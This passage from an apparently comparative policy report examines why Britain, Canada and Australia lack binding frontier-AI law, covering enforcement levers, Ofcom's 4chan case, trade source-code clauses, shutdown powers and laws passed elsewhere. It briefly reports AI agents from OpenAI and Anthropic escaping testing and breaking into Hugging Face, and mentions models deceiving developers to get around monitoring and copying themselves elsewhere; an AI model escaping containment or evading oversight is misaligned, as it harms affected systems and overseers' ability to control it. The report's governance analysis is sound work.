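Fines on local subsidiaries are more powerful, at least against companies that would lose a lot by leaving Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. A small American developer could close its British office, but Google could hardly do the same. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, so Parliament would have to state clearly in an Act that one can be liable for what the other does.

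If a company refuses to cooperate, a court can order internet providers to block its service. Many people would get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location. When Britain introduced age checks for pornography in July 2025, VPN apps topped the download charts.

| Lever | Effect on testing inside an American laboratory | Effect on freely downloadable models |
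|---|---|---|
| Conditions on sale | Indirect, and only if the developer wants British customers | Can bind British firms that host or sell them, but not a foreign publisher that sells nothing here |
| Public procurement | By contract, for suppliers to government | Can keep them out of public services |
| Fines on British subsidiaries | Possible, if the Act makes the subsidiary liable | Only where the publisher has a British subsidiary |
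| Blocking access | None | Can slow new downloads, but not remove existing copies |

All of these work by threatening something the developer has or wants in Britain, so they are strongest against large commercial companies and weakest against a foreign group that gives its models away. None would let an official enter the Californian laboratory and stop a test.

### Ofcom and the American websites

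Ofcom has already had a foreign company refuse to cooperate. The Online Safety Act covers websites with significant numbers of British users, wherever their owners are. One of them is 4chan, an American message board with more than 20 million monthly visitors, about 7% of them British, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026).

4chan ignored Ofcom's requests for information in the spring of 2025. That October, Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus £100 a day, and later confirmed that the daily fines had reached their maximum of £6,000. In March 2026, Ofcom fined 4chan another £450,000 for having no effective age checks to keep children away from pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*. Smaller penalties over its risk assessment and terms of service brought 4chan's fines that year to £520,000.

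4chan's lawyer replied to Ofcom with a joke about a giant hamster. In City AM's *Here's a picture of a hamster*, Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, says that companies may not sell unsafe toys to British children "wherever they're based", and that the digital world should be no different. The principle is fair, but it is harder to enforce against a foreign website than against a foreign toy maker, whose goods customs officers can seize at the port.

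4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech and that notices sent by email had no legal effect in the United States. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, was immune from the lawsuit (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator* reports that the judge said the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Ofcom's victory was only partial, because the forums could still raise their defences if it came to the United States to collect its money.

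Five weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs that companies had paid only two of the 11 fines it had issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British visitors, and three were carrying on as before, according to a Guido Fawkes report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Dawes accepted that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money". Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, treats this as an admission of defeat in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026).

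The fines have mostly failed to raise money. But the Act is meant to protect people in Britain, and the four sites that blocked British visitors did much of what a court order would have achieved. Ofcom has further options against the other sites. Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* lists court orders, besides blocking, that could remove a site from search results or restrict its payments.

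A British fine on an American AI developer would also be hard to enforce in the United States, even if it had nothing to do with free speech. American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines, and most states' laws on foreign judgments exclude them. But the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have money and staff in Britain, like Meta. Meta, X and TikTok went to court over Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A fine would be harder to enforce against a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models for free and has no British office, as it is against 4chan.

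Congress could also make Ofcom's position worse. Two American bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity when they target Americans' speech, so that those Americans could sue the regulators in US courts. Both bills are about censorship, not AI safety, but a developer might well argue that an order restricting its model's output is censorship.

### Source code clauses in trade agreements

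Trade agreements can limit what a regulator may demand to see. Several protect source code (the instructions programmers write) because companies fear that governments will pass their secrets to local competitors.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) includes Australia, Canada and, since December 2024, Britain. In a typical clause, it bars members from requiring "transfer of, or access to, source code" owned by a person from another member as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The clause covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It has no specific exception for regulators' inspections, though a government can require changes to code so that it complies with the law. The agreement also has general exceptions, including one for essential security interests.

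The UK–Japan agreement of 2020 goes further by protecting "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and it isn't limited to mass-market software. But it lets regulators and courts demand code for purposes such as an investigation or inspection. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has much the same rule, with an exception for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided that the regulator protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

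These clauses cover only companies from the countries that signed them. The United States is not in the CPTPP, Britain has no free trade agreement with it that contains such a clause, and Australia's 2004 agreement with it doesn't mention source code. So of the three countries, only Canada owes this protection to American developers in general. An American company might still claim it in Britain or Australia if a Japanese subsidiary owned the software.

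It is also unclear whether the clauses cover a model's weights, which are its most important part. Weights are numbers produced by training, not written instructions, and no trade tribunal seems to have decided whether they count as source code or an algorithm. Most of AISI's published tests wouldn't raise the question, because testers can give a model tasks and study its behaviour without seeing any code. But they might need the code to check the software that keeps an agent inside its test environment.

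Kristina Irion (2021), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a study of European AI rules that source code clauses could hinder independent audits. The risk is greatest for a law that makes every developer hand over its code before selling anything, because such a routine check seems harder to justify as a "specific" inspection than an inquiry after a break-in. Legislators could avoid most of the problem through careful drafting, by requiring access to the model before release and asking for code only when something has gone wrong. A duty to report incidents would not be affected, because it doesn't require access to code, so source code clauses are a poor explanation for having no law.

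### Federal powers in Canada and Australia

The UK Parliament can legislate on AI for the whole country. In Canada and Australia, courts can strike down a federal AI law that falls outside the subjects the constitution assigns to the federal parliament.

Canada's provinces control "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts and ordinary business. The failed AI act was evidently drafted with this in mind, to fit the federal powers over trade and criminal law. Its stated purposes were to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems and to prohibit conduct that could cause serious harm.

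The Supreme Court of Canada has read the federal trade power narrowly but left room for some federal laws. In 2011 it rejected a federal securities law because it would have taken over the day-to-day regulation of the industry. In 2018 it accepted a narrower plan aimed at risks to the whole financial system. A law on the few AI models that could cause a national disaster would be closer to the 2018 plan.

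A criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a purpose such as protecting people from a threat. In 2020 the court relied on this power to uphold, by five votes to four, a law that stops companies from demanding genetic tests. The close vote makes the precedent less secure, and an AI law that mostly involved licences and paperwork would look less like criminal law than a ban would.

Parliament can also act on matters of national concern that the provinces cannot deal with separately. The court upheld a minimum national carbon price on this basis in 2021, by six to three, partly because one province's failure to act would harm the others. Two years later it ruled, by five to two, that most of a federal law on environmental assessments was unconstitutional because it let federal officials approve or reject projects based on matters under provincial control. A court might uphold a frontier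 law for the same reason as the carbon price. A horizontal law that covered every lender and employer would be much more likely to be struck down. These limits are a good reason to keep any replacement for Canada's AI act narrow, although they did not defeat the act itself, since no court ruled on it.

Australia's government has an easier task because the constitution lets the federal parliament make laws about "foreign corporations, and trading or financial corporations", which covers OpenAI and almost any other commercial developer. In the leading case, in 2006, the High Court upheld a national employment law under this power by five to two. The federal parliament also has power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services", which would probably cover an individual who puts a dangerous model online. The constitution's implied protection of political communication might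 limit rules on chatbots' political output, but it would have little effect on a duty to contain a model during testing.

A treaty would let Australia's parliament pass laws to carry it out, even on subjects it could not otherwise legislate on. It would not give Canada's parliament the same power, because a 1937 ruling leaves provincial subjects to the provinces whatever treaties the federal government signs.

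### The rejected shutdown power

British ministers rejected an emergency shutdown power in September, arguing that blocking a model at home does not stop it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, agreed that switching off access at home would "do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

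Alex Sobel's amendment to the cyber bill covered computers in Britain, so that point, though true, is mostly an answer to a different proposal. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, ministers could have ordered British data centres, or AI systems running in them, to shut down. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and they could have challenged an order in the High Court. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the power would help if somebody used British data centres for cyber attacks.

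If criminals rented servers in Manchester and used AI agents to attack hospitals, shutting down the servers would stop the agents unless they had already copied themselves elsewhere. If the servers were in Virginia, a British order would have no effect, and ministers would have to ask the Americans for help. The government's argument is therefore good for servers abroad but weak for servers in Britain. Applied consistently, it would also count against many ordinary criminal laws, since banning a weapon in Britain doesn't stop people from making it abroad.

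A better objection to the power is that a data centre hosting a dangerous agent may also hold patient records or run a bank's payments, so a mistaken shutdown order could do more damage than the attack. Another is that ministers may already have some power to act, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make very broad emergency regulations, although no government used that power in its first two decades. Lord Clement-Jones complained that the security services and regulators have no "specific agile statutory mechanism" to force a shutdown. He is probably right that the existing powers are neither specific nor agile, because general emergency powers don't make data centres practise shutting down. The equipment and exercises may have been the most useful part of Sobel's proposal.

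### International agreement before national law

A country that can't control what happens in another's laboratories has reason to seek an agreement with the countries that can. American and Chinese officials, unlike British ones, could enter most of the world's frontier laboratories if their own laws let them. An agreement would also reduce each government's fear of losing investment by acting alone.

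Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree his Manchester Compact at the leaders' summit Britain hosts on 27–28 November 2027. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to put into effect. In Liam Byrne's transcript of the 30 November hearing, the prime minister suggests that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". That would let outsiders see internal testing, access that a British law can't easily secure.

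But on 2 September 2026 all G20 members, including Britain, endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American proposal for light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The principles are not binding. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that they favour existing sector regulators and rules for demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. Burnham has about a year to persuade the same governments to go much further.

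Burnham may not need every country to join. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that one insider told Politico Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing". The article adds that few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably begin private talks instead of making a big move when he takes over the G20 presidency in Miami this December. A coalition without the United States and China would leave out the countries where companies build most frontier models. It could still be useful if its members set the same conditions on sale, because a developer would find it much harder to give up a dozen markets than one.

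Britain would probably need a new law even if the talks succeeded. A treaty does not change British law until Parliament passes an Act, and a G20 compact is likely to be a political promise, which is weaker than a treaty. Waiting for agreement therefore only delays drafting a bill. Meanwhile, the number of voluntary texts is growing. On 4 December, King Charles launched a set of AI principles with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation.

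The 2008 financial crisis is also an awkward precedent for going to the G20 first. In February 2009, almost two months before Gordon Brown hosted the G20 in London, Parliament passed the Banking Act. It gave the authorities new powers to deal with failing banks, and the G20 endorsed international standards on the same subject in 2011. Governments in 2008 also had bank regulators with legal powers to carry out whatever the leaders agreed, while Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI.

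National laws have come before treaties in other fields. The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, then spent two decades persuading other rich countries to sign a convention that did the same. It also banned most aerosols containing chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American companies already bound by these rules had a reason to want their foreign competitors bound by them too.

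Britain has less influence than the United States, and other countries won't always follow its example. It introduced a digital services tax six years ago and is still waiting for a global agreement to replace the tax. But a British law on frontier AI could be useful even if no other country copied it. Inspectors could learn at Google DeepMind in London how to check a developer's containment, and Britain could offer the G20 a method it had already tried.

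Burnham has said that waiting for the summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Yet Mondaq expects the next King's Speech no earlier than late 2027, so a bill held until then would probably not become law before 2028. Ministers could avoid that delay by introducing a short bill in the current session, with a power to change its technical standards to match whatever the G20 agrees.

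## Where binding rules on advanced AI did pass

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed binding rules for frontier developers. An obstacle that those legislatures overcame can't fully explain why Britain, Canada and Australia have no such rules. But a law can pass without giving anyone much control over developers. By early December 2026, South Korea had suspended its fines, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

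### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Most of it concerns how organisations use AI, but one chapter covers companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

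The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into this group. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice or in another way.

The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, but it could not do so until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are fairly close to those British MPs want for their own regulator, except that developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

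The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

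Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can respond to an escape but can't set conditions for the test. OpenAI may have another defence, because its agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's powers began.

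In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

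### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached the president. The ruling and opposition parties had agreed on the bill, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

Much of South Korea's AI act promotes the AI industry or deals with everyday uses, such as labelling AI-generated images. It also requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to incidents. These requirements apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to AlgeriaTech. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reports that only a few models are likely to qualify.

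The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,400. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with worldwide sales of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, nearly 30,000 times as much. The Korean fines apply to failures such as not appointing a local representative, refusing an inspection or ignoring an order to correct a problem (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)). A developer that neglected its safety duties would therefore apparently be fined only if it also ignored an order to correct the problem.

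### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used its findings in a new bill, SB 53 (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

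New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

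| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
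| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office that makes rules | Attorney General |

These laws turn some of the companies' voluntary commitments into binding ones, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But the developer still writes the framework and, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop a promise to pause development, as long as it explained why.

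The annual audit in Illinois is the strongest duty in the three laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since they need expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. Auditors will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, but not whether that framework is strict enough.

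The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In the Illinois text, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

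The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and probably caused far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, but its lawyers could have made a good argument that it didn't have to. California's definition is similar. Lawmakers narrowed parts of it before passage to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The state laws may go further than the AI Act on internal testing, though. Developers' frameworks must cover risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. California and Illinois also require confidential summaries of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries would give officials some warning of a dangerous testing programme, although none of the three laws lets them stop a test.

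Only California's law was in force by December 2026. Its first public summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works.

### Japan and Italy

Japan's parliament passed an AI act in May 2025, three months after the government introduced it. The act set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government policy on AI. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and offer advice. The act has no penalties, so a frontier developer could ignore this advice without breaking an enforceable rule, which makes the act little stronger than a voluntary code.

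Italy's law, in force since October 2025, does have penalties. Someone who harms another person by spreading a deepfake without that person's consent can go to prison for up to five years. The law also requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI and gives two national agencies the job of supervising AI. But it states that it creates no obligations for general-purpose models beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so the binding rules on frontier developers in Italy come from the EU.

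### Softening and delay after passage

The EU amended its AI Act in the summer of 2026, a few days before rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, were due to begin. The amendment postponed those rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. One reason for the delays was that many of the technical standards were unfinished, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment also weakened companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, and now requires them only to support staff in learning about it.

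The amendment delayed much of the EU's horizontal law, but it did not roll back any duty already in force (*Digital Omnibus on AI*), including those on general-purpose models. It also strengthened the AI Office and banned "nudification" tools and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. British ministers also acted quickly on abuse images.

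South Korea softened its AI act before it took effect. The science ministry rejected calls to suspend the act's duties but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It then suspended fines for at least a year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

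Reports differ on what the ministry can do during the grace period. AlgeriaTech says it can still investigate companies and order them to suspend a dangerous service. But Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that the grace period delays fact-finding investigations as well as fines. Yoo's account is probably more reliable because it is based on the government's own announcement.

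New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on the condition that legislators weaken it. She complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Critics of Canada's AI act had made a similar complaint. The legislators agreed to rewrite the bill to resemble California's law. The rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The rewrite also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

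New York Law Journal (2025) attributes Hochul's changes partly to aggressive lobbying by technology companies and others. This is better public evidence that companies weakened a frontier AI law than anything in the British record. But the law still passed, and New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California did.

The federal government may still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a broad AI act that Colorado passed in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or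 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Only Congress can clearly settle the matter. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so her version may have the better chance of passing, though Trump could veto it.

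### The cases compared

The ratings in this table for American pressure and for reliance on sector regulators are rough judgements. "Narrow" means a bill covers only frontier developers.

| Place | Form of government | Control of the legislative agenda | Home developers | Exposure to American pressure | Breadth of the bill | Prior reliance on sector regulators | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
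| EU | Union of 27 states | Commission proposes, and MEPs and governments amend | Some, such as Mistral | High | Broad | Medium | Duties and fines in force |
| South Korea | Presidential | Assembly, led by the opposition | Several, such as Naver | High | Broad | Medium | Duties in force, fines suspended |
| California | Separately elected governor | Legislature, subject to veto | Most of the leaders | High, from Washington | Narrow | Medium | In force |
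| New York | Separately elected governor | Legislature, subject to veto | Few | High, from Washington | Narrow | Medium | Passed but not in force |
| Illinois | Separately elected governor | Legislature, subject to veto | No leading ones | High, from Washington | Narrow | Medium | Passed but not in force |
| Japan | Parliamentary | Government without a lower-house majority | Mostly smaller ones | High | Broad | High | Act without penalties |
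| Italy | Parliamentary | Government with a majority | Mostly smaller ones | Medium, mainly through the EU | Broad | Medium | No frontier duties beyond the EU's |
| UK | Parliamentary | Government with a large majority | Google DeepMind | High | Narrow, then joined with copyright | High | Bill promised but never introduced |
| Canada | Parliamentary | Government without a majority | Cohere | Very high | Broad, joined with privacy | Medium | Bill died in 2025 |
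| Australia | Parliamentary | Government without a Senate majority | No leading ones | Medium | Broad in 2024, narrow in 2026 | High | First plan dropped, second promised |

### Parliamentary government and control of the agenda

Japan and Italy both passed AI laws, so parliamentary systems can legislate on AI. But none of the five parliamentary countries in the table has created an enforceable national duty on frontier developers beyond EU law. Italy had little reason to duplicate the AI Act, which its government took part in negotiating, as did the governments of Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, which are also parliamentary. A parliamentary system may make a frontier law less likely, but it doesn't prevent one.

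Control of the legislative agenda explains more. Wiener could get his bill to a vote without the governor's support and could try again after the veto. In Britain, Lord Holmes and Alex Sobel could introduce AI bills but had no realistic way to get the Commons to vote on them. South Korea's final act merged 19 bills that members of the National Assembly had introduced. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments and members of the European Parliament added them later.

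In California, South Korea and the EU, people outside the executive had a realistic way to put frontier rules into a bill. Members of the US Congress can also write their own bills, but Congress has not passed a binding frontier law, so this access does not guarantee one. Executives also kept a lot of influence over the content, as Newsom and Hochul showed.

Tsebelis's full theory of veto players, which depends on what they want as well as how many there are, is easier to defend than a version that predicts only that more veto players mean less legislation. Many more people had to agree to the AI Act than to a British law, yet the EU passed the broadest law in the table and Britain passed none. The Commission, the European Parliament and enough governments preferred some law to none, while British ministers did not want one enough to introduce it.

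The Japanese case also weakens the idea that a minority government can't pass an AI law. The ruling coalition had lost its lower-house majority seven months before the act passed. But the act imposed no penalties, so opposition parties could support it fairly easily, and passing it was much easier than what Canada's minority government was attempting.

### Home developers and American pressure

California was the first American state to pass a law on frontier AI, even though it hosts leading developers. Its legislators may have worried less about losing investment than those in a country hoping to attract a data centre, because the developers' staff, investors and offices were already there. But Illinois has no leading frontier developer and passed a stricter law, so a state doesn't need to host the industry to regulate it.

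Europe provides evidence that home developers can influence governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's planned binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. They failed, perhaps because no government can set the EU's agenda alone. If France had been deciding only for itself, it might well have dropped the binding rules.

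The timing fits the American-pressure explanation. The EU and South Korea both passed their laws before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Since then, no country in the table has passed enforceable duties on frontier developers, although Australia has promised some. The pattern is only suggestive, because Britain passed up two chances to legislate before 2025.

A clearer example comes from Utah, which considered a bill in early 2026 with the same compute threshold as California's law. A House committee approved it without dissent, but on 12 February the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports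 that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it but plans to bring it back.

Utah's legislature is Republican, whereas Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois. The White House opposed state AI laws in general, but Democratic governors had much less reason to comply. The effect of its pressure therefore seems to depend on whether politicians need the president's goodwill. British ministers probably need it because of trade, and Canadian ministers certainly do.

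The pressure can also continue after a law passes. Bloomberg reports that the Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington. Washington's response to South Korea's law has been milder so far. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, published by the US International Trade Administration, advises American companies to check that they comply before they launch a product in the country.

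### Breadth of the bill and sector regulators

A narrow bill is not always easier to pass. The EU and South Korea passed broad laws, while Britain's narrow bill never reached Parliament. Breadth may matter more once a law has passed. The EU delayed its rules for AI in recruitment and policing but kept its rules for frontier AI on schedule. Colorado replaced its broad act, while California kept its narrow one. A law that covers thousands of employers, hospitals and banks gives many more people a reason to ask for a delay, and it may need technical standards that nobody has written yet.

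Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill in 2026 even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). It is too early to tell whether the law will survive unchanged.

Reliance on sector regulators fits the cases in the table better. Britain, Australia and Japan relied on them most, and none of the three has enforceable duties on frontier developers. Ministers who think their regulators can manage have less reason to write a new law. The causation could also run the other way, since ministers who don't want a law have reason to praise their existing regulators. Australia's second change of course suggests that this reliance can end quickly after a serious incident.

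Other governments had sector regulators too. The EU has long had detailed rules for medicines, finance and product safety, and American states have consumer protection law and attorneys general to enforce it. The main difference is whether the government treated these as a substitute for new rules or as something to build on.

### Transparency duties and approval before release

None of the laws in the table requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a frontier model. California's first bill would have banned releases that were too risky, but it left that decision to the developer, and the Attorney General could have sued if the developer got it wrong. Even so, Newsom vetoed it. New York dropped a similar ban. The laws that passed mostly require developers to publish their plans, follow them and report what goes wrong.

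Britain's plans look more ambitious in comparison. Even Labour's narrow 2024 bill would have required government testing before release, which no American state does. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator that could forbid a release, which is a stronger power than any in the state laws. The nearest equivalent is the Commission's power to restrict a model, which it has not yet used.

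A British government that wanted a law quickly could copy California's. The main developers already publish safety frameworks, so they would have to change little to comply. The law would achieve less in Britain than it did in California, because anyone in Britain can already read what the companies publish in California. It would be more useful if it also required companies to send incident reports directly to British officials. Australia learned of the Medicare breach three months late, from an email. A duty to report within 72 hours would have been a clear improvement, provided that its definition of an incident covered a break-in that injured nobody.

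Pre-release approval may still be politically possible despite this pattern. China, which is not in the table, already requires companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Those checks deal largely with political content, and we can infer little from them about what a democratic parliament would accept. But they show that officials can run an approval process for chatbots without stopping the industry from growing.

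### The limits of ten cases

Ten cases are too few to separate seven possible explanations, especially when several of the cases are not independent. New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's text, and Italy is bound by the AI Act. The three American states also have Democratic governments, large economies and earlier examples to copy, and any of these might explain their laws better than the factors in the table.

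The choice of cases also makes success look easier than it is. The table includes three states that passed frontier laws but leaves out Utah, the US Congress and dozens of other state legislatures that did not. According to an industry count reported by Broadband Breakfast, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about one in nine. Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier AI, but with fifty legislatures, a few were likely to pass frontier laws. Canada has one federal parliament, which has voted in principle on one AI bill, so its failure to pass a law would not stand out among the American states.
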